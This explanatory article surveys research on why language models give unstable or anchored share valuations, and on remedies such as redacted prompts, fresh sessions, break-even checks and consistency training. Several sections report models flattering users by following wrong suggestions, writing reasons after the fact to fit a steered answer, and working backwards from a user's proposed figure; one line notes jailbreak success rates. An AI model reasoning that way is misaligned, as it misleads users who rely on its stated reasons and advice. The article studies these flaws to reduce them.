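| After the cutoff | 2.24% a month | 2.27% a month |

The advantage from stating the purpose disappeared after October 2023, when the model's knowledge ended. This suggests that the extra sentence had led the model to use what it had learned in training about later returns, because an improvement in reading should have lasted past that date. Eliseev and Seleznev found the same kind of hindsight when they used fake dates.

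The effect was nearly as large when the question left out the purpose but the conversation had begun with a user asking whether such scores predict share returns. The prompts in a stability test should therefore all state the same purpose, or none, and each should start in an empty session. A user who asks "I'm thinking of buying this, what is it worth?" may get a different valuation from one who asks "What is this worth?"

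### Stable answers that are wrong

A model can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models statistics about genes and asked them to select 20 borderline genes according to stated criteria. Each model gave the same list in all ten of its runs. The table shows how much each list overlapped with the correct one, from 0 (no genes in common) to 1 (the same genes). It also shows the overlap between the lists produced by two similar wordings of another prompt.

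| Model | Overlap between repeats | Overlap with correct list | Overlap between two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

An overlap of 0.14 means that about five of the 20 genes were right. Claude was the most consistent model and the least accurate. In another task, it listed 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, so it may not have been reading the table properly.

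One wording of the prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. Riasat acknowledges that this difference could have changed the model's task, so Gemini's score of 0.08 may not indicate a fault.

A model can also give stable answers because they don't depend on the details of the case. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that one model gave every bank the same score, 0.85. In the forecasting study, a model that always answered 50 per cent would pass the checks on opposites and paraphrases, even though its answers would contain no information about the events being forecast.

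Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to forecast better. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error reached 0.92. But adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent didn't reliably improve its accuracy. Better models may just happen to be more consistent, so a tester can reject a model for being inconsistent, but consistency isn't enough reason to approve one.

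A model can also give the same answer when a changed question calls for a different one. In *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had four Qwen models choose between two US shares at a time from a set of about 150, with each pair shown in both orders and with three repeats. The models tended to prefer large companies. Their preferences mostly stayed the same whether the question was about risk, growth, trading patterns or company accounts, and varied most for technology companies.

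A large company might rightly rank first on several of these criteria. But the safest share is usually not the fastest-growing one, so a good test of stability includes at least one question that should change the answer.

### Whether there is a view to find

The model may have no fixed assessment of a company and instead generate one to suit each prompt. This fits well with the effects of an employer's name and a stated purpose, since neither is a reason to assess the company differently.

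A model's stated views can also shift over a long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Grok 4's stated positions on political questions shifted by 27.2 per cent after it read long texts on politics. Models' stated beliefs and actions also shifted by different amounts. After debates with another model, Claude Sonnet 4's stated beliefs shifted by 24.9 per cent and its choices of action by 40 per cent. Some of this change is reasonable, since good arguments should be able to change a view. A longer context also doesn't always make answers drift, as GPT-5's stated positions shifted by only 1.7 per cent when it did its own research instead.

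The best evidence that a model can hold a more settled view comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules*. They gave three GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra nine characteristics of about 50 Chinese companies, such as recent returns and dividend yield, with the names and dates removed. The models ranked the companies using data from many months. For each model, the researchers fitted a simple weighted sum of the nine characteristics to its rankings for 2014 to 2019. They used the same weights to predict its rankings for the next 72 months.

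The predicted and actual rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. In pools of about 300 and 500 companies, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.99. A model that made up a new approach for each prompt could hardly be so predictable. The formula was much worse at predicting which individual shares would enter or leave a model's top fifth after a change in the data, which are the changes an investor would act on.

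The audit by Bakshi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They reworded the request for advice in three ways, including one in the client's own voice and one that required the model to act in the client's best interest. Rewording changed the average effect of a household's two answers about risk on its recommended share of stocks by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The models' response to those answers was therefore stable, but the advice itself may not have been, because a wording that added ten percentage points to every client's recommended share of stocks would have left the effect unchanged.

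Both sets of results make sense if models have stable rules for combining the figures in a prompt but often lack a stable view of what they are asked to estimate. The model that always adds 50 per cent to the market price is an extreme case, because a one-line formula would predict its valuations perfectly. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that strong models have stable estimates on some yes-or-no questions.

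A tester can use the results without settling the dispute. If the share costs $180 and the four routes imply values from $150 to $216, the advice depends on how the user asks, so the model has no usable recommendation. If the routes imply values from $200 to $230, the estimate is still imprecise, but every route supports buying at $180.

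## Why one number can move the whole answer

The invented model valued the same share at $150 by one route and $216 by another. A language model usually has no stored valuation to look up. It computes an answer from the text in its context, and any number in that text can affect the result.

### From a number in the prompt to a figure in the answer

Suppose the prompt gives a share price of $180 and the model is about to write its estimate.

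1. The software splits the prompt into tokens and converts each one into a long list of numbers.
2. These lists pass through a series of layers, 28 of them in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to later ones, so information about the price reaches the place where the estimate will go.
3. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software turns the scores into the probabilities from which it draws the next token.

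The conversion in the third step is

probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all possible tokens

The $180 affects the answer by raising some scores and lowering others. No separate step removes irrelevant numbers first, so the model must have learned in training to give a share price some weight and a street number almost none.

Some models write numbers one digit at a time, so the first digit limits what the figure can be. If the software samples a 2 as the first of three digits, the estimate will be between $200 and $299, however strong the case for $150 was. The model then writes its reasons and advice with that figure in its context. This influence of earlier text on later text could also explain why a model's answers fall into two clusters. If one run happens to begin with "the shares look cheap" and another with "the shares look fully valued", each opening makes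 a different estimate more likely.

*Beyond the Opening* (2026) shows that a single early token can affect how long a model's reasoning runs. On school maths problems, reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was much longer on average than reasoning that began with "To" or "First". Harder problems might have prompted different openings, so the researchers made the model start its reasoning on each problem with each of the four words. The difference remained. But the experiment measured length, and longer reasoning may reach the same conclusion.

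The order of the text matters because a model that writes from left to right can't use reasons it has not yet written. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a prompt designed to improve reasoning stopped working when other instructions made the model state its conclusion first. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in a text in any order, and found that they often settled the answer before most of the reasoning above it. When the prompt reserved one token for the answer, making the model fill it in later improved accuracy more than delaying a reasoning token by the same amount.

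### When the answer forms before the reasons

Even when a model gives its reasons first, they may not determine its answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict how five small open models would answer yes-or-no questions. They used each model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, from just before it began to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the predictions scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on three of the four tasks. They scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on the fourth, logic problems, where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

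The researchers then changed the activations to push the model towards the opposite answer, and its written reasons often changed to fit. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi wrote that he was a basketball player, and used this to support the wrong answer. Sometimes the reasons stayed true, but the conclusion no longer followed from them.

An answer that forms early can still change. Cox and colleagues replaced some models' reasoning with a misleading argument, and on questions about historical anachronisms this reversed more than half of the correct answers for every model. So the result can depend on both the figure a model forms early and the text it has already written. A valuation that needs several steps of arithmetic is probably more like the logic problems than one the model can guess immediately.

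A model can also treat the user's number as the answer its reasoning has to reach. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, when a user gave it a hard maths problem and suggested an answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. Working backwards could justify almost any share valuation. With next year's payment at $5 and a required return of 8 per cent, permanent growth of 4.67 per cent gives a value of $150, and 6.15 per cent gives $270. To justify $270 instead of $150, a model only has to raise the growth rate by about 1.5 percentage points, and few readers would question the change. The rewritten justifications in the T-shirt experiment may have arisen this way, but nobody has traced those answers inside the model.

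### Why confidence protects

The same change in the scores has a large effect on an undecided model and a small one on a confident model. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a number in the prompt raises the log-odds of the anchor's value by 1.

| Probability without the anchor | Probability with the anchor | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
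| 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points |

When a model is choosing between $150 and an anchor of $180, the anchor raises its average estimate by about $7 if the model was evenly divided beforehand, but by only $2.25 if it was 95 per cent sure of $150. At temperature zero, the confident model would still write $150 every time. A model that initially gave $180 a probability of 45 per cent would switch to $180, because the anchor would raise that probability to 69 per cent. A tester who reads only the answers could therefore see a complete reversal in this model but miss the anchor's influence on the confident one.

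Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether confident models resist anchors. They used 50 factual questions, such as how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. Before each question, they added a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on a low or high number (64 or 79 for Gandhi). They measured the probability a model gave each of nine fixed answers with and without this sentence. They defined the model's confidence as the highest probability it gave any answer without the anchor, and the anchor's effect as the share of probability that moved between answers.

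The six models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the share of probability that moved was about 4 percentage points smaller. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for confidence, so the anchor had about as little effect on models that were confidently wrong as on models that were confidently right. Owusu and Feldman found the same pattern when they extended the test to 99 questions.

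High anchors also had more effect than low ones. In the models trained to follow instructions, the average estimate moved towards the high anchor on 78 to 86 per cent of questions, but towards the low anchor on only 50 to 64 per cent. Chance alone would give about 50 per cent. The study doesn't explain the difference.

Most commercial models don't provide these probabilities, but the baseline gives a rough idea of them. If 30 runs of a prompt give estimates between $145 and $155, a stray number will probably have less effect than if they range from $80 to $300. Estimates in a narrow range can still be wrong, and the same arithmetic applies to genuine corrections. If a model's estimates cluster tightly around a wrong value, a reliable invoice may change them as little as a number from a slot machine would.

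### Where the pull travels inside a model

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the internal connections that carry an anchor's influence. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options each, including the correct value, a low anchor and a high anchor. They again put an irrelevant slot-machine number before each question, and in the comparison prompt they replaced it with a string of Xs of the same token length. They varied the order of the options so that a preference for a particular letter would not distort the results.

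They tracked the score of the correct option minus the score of the anchor's option. A fall in this gap means the anchor's option has become more competitive. Because the scores are logarithmic, a fall of 1 multiplies the odds of the anchor's option against the correct one by about 2.7.

The table converts the average falls into these multiples. It also shows how far the average estimate moved, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest options. "Instruct" marks a model trained further to follow instructions.

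| Model | Odds of low anchor | Odds of high anchor | Shift after low anchor | Shift after high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | × 3.6 | × 9.9 | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | × 40 | × 1,200 | −14.1% | +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | × 1.1 | × 1.4 | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | × 2.2 | × 4.1 | −6.3% | +2.3% |

An option's odds can rise 1,200-fold while the estimate moves by a fifth of the range, because an option that starts with a tiny probability can still be unlikely after such an increase. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the low anchor moved the estimate further than the high one did, so high anchors don't always have the stronger effect.

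To find where the influence travels, the researchers saved the model's activations from both prompts. They then ran the prompt with the Xs again, left a chosen set of connections alone, and replaced everything else with activations from the prompt with the number. If the gap stayed close to its original value, the chosen connections accounted for most of the anchor's effect:

recovery = (gap with chosen connections kept − gap with the number) / (gap with the Xs − gap with the number)

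If the gap is 2 with the Xs, 0 with the number and 1.8 when the chosen connections are kept, the recovery is 90 per cent. A model has too many connections to test every combination, so Owusu and colleagues first ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the gap.

Within each model, low and high anchors acted through nearly identical layers. About two-thirds of the top 5 per cent of connections were the same for both, and connections identified using one anchor worked almost as well for the other. This suggests that each model uses a shared pathway, whether the number raises or lowers the answer.

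Further training to follow instructions left the influence in roughly the same layers but changed which connections mattered most. For low anchors in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own top 5 per cent of connections gave 92 per cent recovery, while the top 5 per cent from the Instruct version gave only 29 per cent. For high anchors, the connections often transferred well between the two versions.

The location also varied between model families. The influence was concentrated in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models but in earlier layers of the Llama models. Huang and colleagues also found that anchors acted mainly in the early layers, but they examined the internals of only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten questions. Their description of anchoring as shallow may therefore apply to Llama and not to language models in general.

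### Dividing the effect among parts of the prompt

A tester can also test which part of the prompt caused a change without examining the model's layers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) divided a version of the wheel-of-fortune question into four parts: the opening scene, the higher-or-lower question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. These parts can be present or absent in 16 combinations, eight of which lack the anchor. The anchor's contribution was the average change in an answer's log-probability from adding the anchor to each of those eight.

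Six small, old models scored every answer from 0 to 100 per cent. Replacing an anchor of 10 with 65 usually raised their estimates, by a median of about 7 percentage points across the models. But the anchor's measured contribution didn't always rise too, and in GPT-Neo-125M it often fell while the estimate increased.

This disagreement can arise because the measure averages the anchor's contribution over all 101 answers, so it mostly shows whether the number made percentages in general more likely. A number could make the answer "70 per cent" more likely and "20 per cent" less likely, and the two effects would cancel out in the average even though the estimate had risen. For the share, a tester would learn more by measuring the contribution to high and low valuations separately. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the model's internal mechanism.

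### An unrelated picture that changes an investment

Context that contains no numbers can still change financial advice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) tested eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Each model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75 per cent of the time and a bad one 25 per cent. Zheng didn't tell the models which kind of stock they had, but showed them its result after each of six choices.

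If p is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. This is better than $3 only when p is above 80 per cent. After k gains in n rounds, the correct probability is

p = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

One more gain than losses gives 75 per cent, and two more give 90 per cent. To maximise expected payoff, a model should therefore choose the stock only when gains outnumber losses by at least two.

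Before each choice, the models received a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. The instructions stated that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Replacing the most negative pictures with the most positive ones still raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the correct ones, so they had the information they needed to choose well.

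The picture seems to have influenced the models' choices through the text they wrote about it. For the same picture, models chose the stock more often when the memories they described were more positive. Once Zheng accounted for the tone of this text, the picture no longer had a significant effect. That fits the token-by-token explanation, because the text is still in the context when the model chooses, but Zheng did not examine the models' activations.

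The pictures explain only part of the gap between the models' probabilities and their choices, since the gap was still large in a version without pictures. The prompt also required a one-word answer, "stock" or "bond", which left no room to work out the expected payoff. The pictures had less effect when the models reported high confidence, and less on the GPT-5 models than on older ones.

Associations learned in training can have a similar effect. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented financial news and gave them the same choice. The copy trained on good news chose the stock 59 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the copy trained on bad news. For copies trained on good and bad restaurant reviews, the figures were 51 and 42 per cent. A high share price might likewise make a model more optimistic by leading it to draw on what it learned about successful companies,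 but Zheng did not test prices.

### Is anchoring unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that any model that processes text in order must be subject to anchoring. Their proof assumes that attention gives some weight to at least one earlier token and that no token can draw on later ones. They conclude that if an anchor comes before a question, the answer must contain some information about the anchor.

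Even if this were true, the theorem would not show anchoring, which the paper defines as an estimate that rises with the anchor. An answer also contains information about the anchor if the estimate moves away from it, or if the model adds a sentence dismissing it.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the assumptions either. A model could pass information between tokens normally but have a final layer that always gives "$150" the highest score by a huge margin. It would satisfy both assumptions, but its answer would contain essentially no information about the anchor. Later steps can therefore discard what attention has passed on, and a useful model could learn to discard only irrelevant numbers.

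The paper's estimate of the minimum influence is also impossibly high for an experiment with two equally likely anchors. It multiplies 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and by 2 nats (a unit of information) to get 3.2 nats. Knowing which anchor appeared gives only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and an answer can't contain more information about the anchor than that. Wu and colleagues call their figure a rough estimate, but it is more than four times this maximum.

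Another of their theorems is that averaging removes every effect of the order of n items only if a tester runs all n! possible orders, which is 40,320 for eight sentences. A random sample of orders gives a good approximation. Averaging over orders would not remove anchoring, because the anchor is present in every order.

The researchers also tested 12 models, all now more than two years old, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. They report anchoring rates of 38 to 51 per cent for the six models they list. In more recent experiments, random numbers barely changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anchors typically had no effect on gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions, even though it also generates text one token at a time. Generating text this way makes anchoring possible, but the size of the effect depends on what the model has learned and on the question.

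### From a multiple-choice answer to a long recommendation

Most of the evidence about internal pathways comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because researchers can read and change their activations. Large models that write one token at a time also turn scores into probabilities, so the arithmetic of confidence applies to them too. We don't know whether they use the same pathway for high and low anchors. Qwen and Llama models of similar size differ in where the anchor's influence is concentrated, so we can't safely assume that GPT-6.1 Sol works like either.

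Leading models' resistance to random numbers could come from greater confidence, training that taught them to ignore such numbers, or both. We can't tell which from their behaviour alone. Developers can look inside their own models, but in 2025 Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that understanding the result took a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. A valuation prompt with company accounts attached contains thousands of words.

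The answer format also affects anchoring. When Owusu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nine options, both anchors moved the estimate in the expected direction on 66 per cent of questions. With two options, they did so on only 2 per cent. If the number of options can change the result that much, a multiple-choice test can't show how large the effect would be in free text.

A number has many more chances to influence a long recommendation than a multiple-choice answer. If a stray number had an independent 3 per cent chance of changing the argument at each of 20 points, it would change at least one point in 46 per cent of answers. But a long answer also gives the model more chances to correct a valuation that doesn't fit the company's earnings. The answers in the multiple-choice experiments are single letters, so those experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

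A tester with an open model can measure this by supplying the start of the answer. Every run would use the same prompt, with a share price of $180, but half of the answers would begin with "I value the share at $150" and the other half with "I value the share at $270". If the model generates reasons for whichever figure it starts with and a recommendation to match, those reasons do not check the estimate. If it often abandons $270 after working through the earnings, the later text is correcting the early figure.

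## Reducing dependence on a single number

A user can change the model's input, do the arithmetic elsewhere or ask the same question several times, but can't edit the model's activations. A developer can also retrain the model. Adding a sentence to the prompt is the easiest remedy but one of the least reliable.

### Adding an instruction

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* tested five remedies, including the one most users would try first, telling the model to ignore the number. Lou and Sun put 62 questions from a prediction game to GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, running each version of a question 30 times. One question asked for Sunday's temperature in Ottawa and gave the previous Sunday's, 68°F. Some versions added an expert's prediction of 60°F or 76°F.

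Lou and Sun found that high hints produced higher answers than low ones in all but 11 of 162 comparisons. Nine of the exceptions came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The effect was strongest for the 12 questions with expert predictions, so they tried the remedies on those. The two Ottawa predictions were 16 degrees apart, and the table shows the gap between the average answers given after each.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
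|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3° | 12.7° |
| Reason step by step | 15.9° | 15.0° |
| State general principles first | 14.8° | 15.5° |
| Ignore the expert's prediction | 15.6° | 13.9° |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 14.9° | 15.0° |

On one other question, the instruction to ignore the expert more than halved GPT-4o's gap, but no instruction helped consistently.

The fifth remedy was to show GPT-4 both experts' predictions at once. Its average answer for Ottawa was then 68.5°F, compared with 68°F when it saw neither. This worked on eight of the 12 questions. On the other four, each prediction alone raised the answer, and showing both gave a result roughly midway between the two raised answers. GPT-4 was probably averaging the predictions, which helps only when one is too high and the other too low. The results were compared with GPT-4's answer when it saw neither prediction, not with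 the real temperature, so they don't show that the forecasts improved.

A warning to disregard an earlier answer can work on one task and fail on another. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1 graded a summary, a low earlier score reduced the grade by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. The warning used 6 per cent more tokens and the analysis 18 per cent more. When GPT-4.1 labelled marketing messages, a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy by about 8 percentage points without the warning but did not lower it with the warning.

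*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that anchoring fell modestly on all five test items when the prompt asked models to restate the anchor before answering. The reduction was not statistically significant, and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned the anchor less on questions where it had less effect, so drawing attention to it could also increase its effect.

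Broader instructions have had mixed results in investment advice. In *Biased echoes*, published in PLOS ONE, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how clients of different ages and with different willingness to take risks should invest $10,000. They compared the 270 resulting portfolios with a global share fund. The models put more than 93 per cent of their share investments in the United States, compared with 59 per cent for the fund. They also favoured recently popular shares.

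The researchers then added one sentence at a time to the ChatGPT prompt. "I don't want to pay any management fees" did not significantly reduce fees. A request to avoid "lack of diversification, cluster risks, and active management" lowered fees and brought the share of popular stocks close to the fund's, though the US share was still about 80 per cent. A request for socially responsible investments also reduced the US share, but raised fees and concentrated money in utilities.

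ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old. Winder and colleagues found similar risks in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not test the added sentences on those models. An investor might also have good reasons to hold more US shares than a world fund does. Even with the better prompt, the user had to know which mistakes to name.

### Keeping the number out of the prompt

A model can't use a number it isn't given. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared withholding information from a model with telling the model to ignore it. Two models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers measured how far each answer was, in log-odds, from the same model's answer to a prompt that left out race and gender.

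| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted copy added after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions somewhat reduced the models' average preference for particular groups, but moved individual answers further from those the models gave without the information. Starting a fresh session with a properly redacted prompt avoids the problem.

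It is better for the user to set up that session than to leave it to the model. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender and gave it the option of consulting a fresh copy of itself, it used that option in only 24 per cent of cases. Qwen used it in 30 per cent, and most of its redacted prompts still revealed the person's gender through pronouns. A prompt can also reveal a share price indirectly. For example, earnings of $5 a share and a price-to-earnings ratio of 20 give a price of $100.

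In the invented share example, the user would give the model the company's accounts without the share price, write down the model's valuation, and compare it with the market price outside the conversation. This takes one extra session. The valuation also leaves out the evidence in the market price, which the user can add back by giving the price an explicit weight. The method fails if the model identifies the company and uses an old price from its training data.

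Getting the model's estimate before mentioning a colleague's figure is useful only if the user saves the estimate and compares the two outside the conversation. In the T-shirt experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved much further towards a suggested price when the suggestion came after its first answer.

### Starting again after a correction

If a wrong figure has already shaped an answer, the user can open a new session and write one complete prompt with the right figure. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task. The models performed 39 per cent worse on average when they received instructions over several messages instead of all at once. They often made early assumptions, attempted a final answer too soon and then relied on it too much.

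Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still perform worse over several messages than with a single prompt. They trained small models to match the answers those models gave to a single prompt, which recovered 92 to 100 per cent of single-prompt performance. Software can also do the rewriting. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a program turned the user's messages into explicit instructions, which significantly reduced the loss in performance.

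These experiments mostly concern missing details, not corrections, so they support restarting only indirectly. A more direct reason to restart is that models often return to an old value when it remains beside the new one. The new prompt should therefore leave out the old price, every ratio calculated from it and the model's earlier valuation, and so should any stored notes and attached files. If the old value matters, for example to explain why the price rose, both values should be dated.

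Restarting takes a few minutes and may lose a useful clarification from the first conversation. If the model writes the summary for the new session, it may copy the mistake into that summary. Restarting also can't correct a model's tendency to add 50 per cent to any market price.

### Asking what would reverse the advice

A break-even question asks the model for an input's switching value, the point at which the advice changes. Suppose the model values the share at $150 and the user will buy only if the upside is at least 20 per cent. The highest acceptable price is

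break-even price = value / (1 + required upside) = $150 / 1.20 = $125

The user now has a rule that still works when the price changes. The advice is to buy at $100 and not to buy at $180. A correction from $100 to $110 doesn't change the advice, but one from $124 to $126 reverses it.

One valuation gives a misleadingly exact threshold, so the user should also ask for a range and the assumptions behind each end. If the range is $126 to $180, the break-even prices are $105 and $150. Whichever end is right, buying makes sense below $105 and doesn't make sense above $150. At prices in between, the user needs a better valuation before relying much on the model's advice.

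The $125 threshold assumes that the market price carries no information about value. If the estimate was $150 at a price of $100 and the price should have a weight of 0.3, the logarithmic formula used earlier gives an estimate at price P of $150 × (P / 100)^0.3. At a price of about $138, the estimate is $165, which is 20 per cent higher, so the break-even rises from $125 to about $138. A model that finds 50 per cent upside at every price has no break-even, although it can still calculate $125 when asked.

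The user can therefore test the stated threshold by asking for a recommendation in fresh sessions at $110 and $150, which are far enough apart to allow for either treatment of the price. If the model advises buying at both, its stated break-even doesn't match its recommendations. The check takes only a few extra runs, but a range can itself centre on an anchor, and asking for five weighted estimates made some models less accurate.

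### Separating assumptions from arithmetic

The model can propose assumptions, and a spreadsheet or short program can do the calculation. For the share, the model might propose a payment of $5 next year, a required return of 8 per cent and permanent growth of 4.67 per cent, with a source or reason for each. The program calculates $5 / (0.08 − 0.0467), or about $150, and then compares the result with the market price. Correcting that price from $100 to $180 changes the upside from 50 to −17 per cent but does not change the valuation.

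Doing the arithmetic in a program prevents the model from calculating upside the wrong way round or leaving an old ratio in the answer. Jhang found that models did much better on probability problems when they were just made to set out the arithmetic first. A program also lets the user inspect the formula and run it again with one assumption changed.

The program can also find the assumption that most affects the advice. At a price of $100, a 20 per cent upside requires a value of $120. The value falls to $120 if permanent growth is 3.83 per cent instead of 4.67. An error of less than one percentage point in growth is therefore enough to reverse the advice, whereas the price would have to rise by 25 per cent to do the same.

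The price can still influence the assumptions. If the model is given the $180 price and raises its growth assumption to 6.15 per cent, the program will correctly calculate $270 from that assumption. The user can reduce this risk by saving the assumptions before revealing the price, and accepting a later change to an assumption only if there is new evidence about it. This takes more work than asking for a valuation, and many decisions have no formula this simple.

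### Combining several answers

Averaging answers from fresh sessions reduces random variation, and using several wordings also reduces the effect of any one wording. Neither removes an influence that all the prompts share. Suppose the right estimate is $150, a price in every prompt raises the answers by $30, and separate runs vary with a standard deviation of $12. The average of 36 runs will usually lie between $176 and $184, and adding more runs will narrow that range around $180 without moving it closer to $150.

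Taking a majority vote across repeated runs can make the advice worse. In the invented five-arm test, two-thirds of the corrected runs wrongly advised buying. A user who takes the majority answer from nine such runs gets the wrong advice 86 per cent of the time.

Combining different models helps if they make different mistakes, but models can share a tendency. For example, most of the models Lee and colleagues tested favoured technology shares. Five estimates in one response are a poor substitute for five separate runs because, as Jhang notes, the model generates each estimate with the earlier ones in its context.

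Varying the evidence can reduce dependence on a single number more than varying the wording of the prompt. The user could ask for one valuation from the accounts and another from comparable companies, without showing the share's own price in either prompt. If the valuations disagree, the reason is worth investigating before averaging them. The main difficulty is finding independent evidence, since two analysts who read the same optimistic forecast will probably make the same mistake.

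### Training models to resist irrelevant cues

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the simpler one, the model answers a question without the cue. The developer then adds a cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, and trains the model to reproduce its original response. The other version trains the model to make its activations on the two prompts more similar for the text after the cue, which both prompts share.

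Training models to match responses and training them on their activations both made models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to follow users' wrong suggestions. The small Gemma 2 2B avoided such suggestions 49 per cent of the time before training on its activations and 64 per cent afterwards. Matching responses did not lower accuracy on ordinary questions.

The method assumes that the clean answer is good. If a model overvalues a company without any cue, the training will teach it to overvalue the company consistently. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, training Gemini to give matching responses cut the success rate of attacks from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent in one test, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests that only looked harmful.

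*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested that concern with four training methods on two small models. It used questions that the models got wrong without help, and added a cue naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue more than half the time. After training, the correct cues had lost about as much influence as the wrong ones.

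A model can reasonably ignore a bare "I believe the answer is B", even when B is correct, because the statement offers no evidence. The result shows that the training did not teach the models to judge suggestions, but it doesn't show that they would reject evidence such as an invoice. The protection also depended on the cue's position. Training placed the cue before the question, and two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect when the cue came at the end of the prompt.

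### Testing whether the model still accepts corrections

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to pressure and to evidence separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note with relevant evidence. They trained four small open models on pairs of better and worse responses, using four sets of questions.

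Training models only to resist pressure made them abandon fewer correct answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the models also became worse at using at least one form of evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on fact-checking questions, the rate of giving in to pressure fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate of correcting mistakes after seeing a note fell by 54 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to use evidence helped, but it did not improve both abilities in seven of the 16 combinations.

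Even before training, the share of mistakes the models corrected was, on average, 7 to 15 percentage points lower when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. Someone correcting a unit cost should therefore attach the invoice rather than just describe it.

A developer can check for this damage by measuring, before and after training, how much an unsupported suggestion changes the model's answer and how much a documented correction changes it. The figures below are invented.

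| Model | Pull of suggestion | Response to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| After selective training | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| After training that suppresses both | 0.15 | 0.30 |

A test that included only wrong suggestions would give both trained models the same score. Gupta and colleagues counted training as selective if the influence of helpful cues fell by at most half as much as the influence of harmful ones. The last model fails this criterion because the influence of helpful cues fell by 0.60, while that of harmful cues fell by 0.65.

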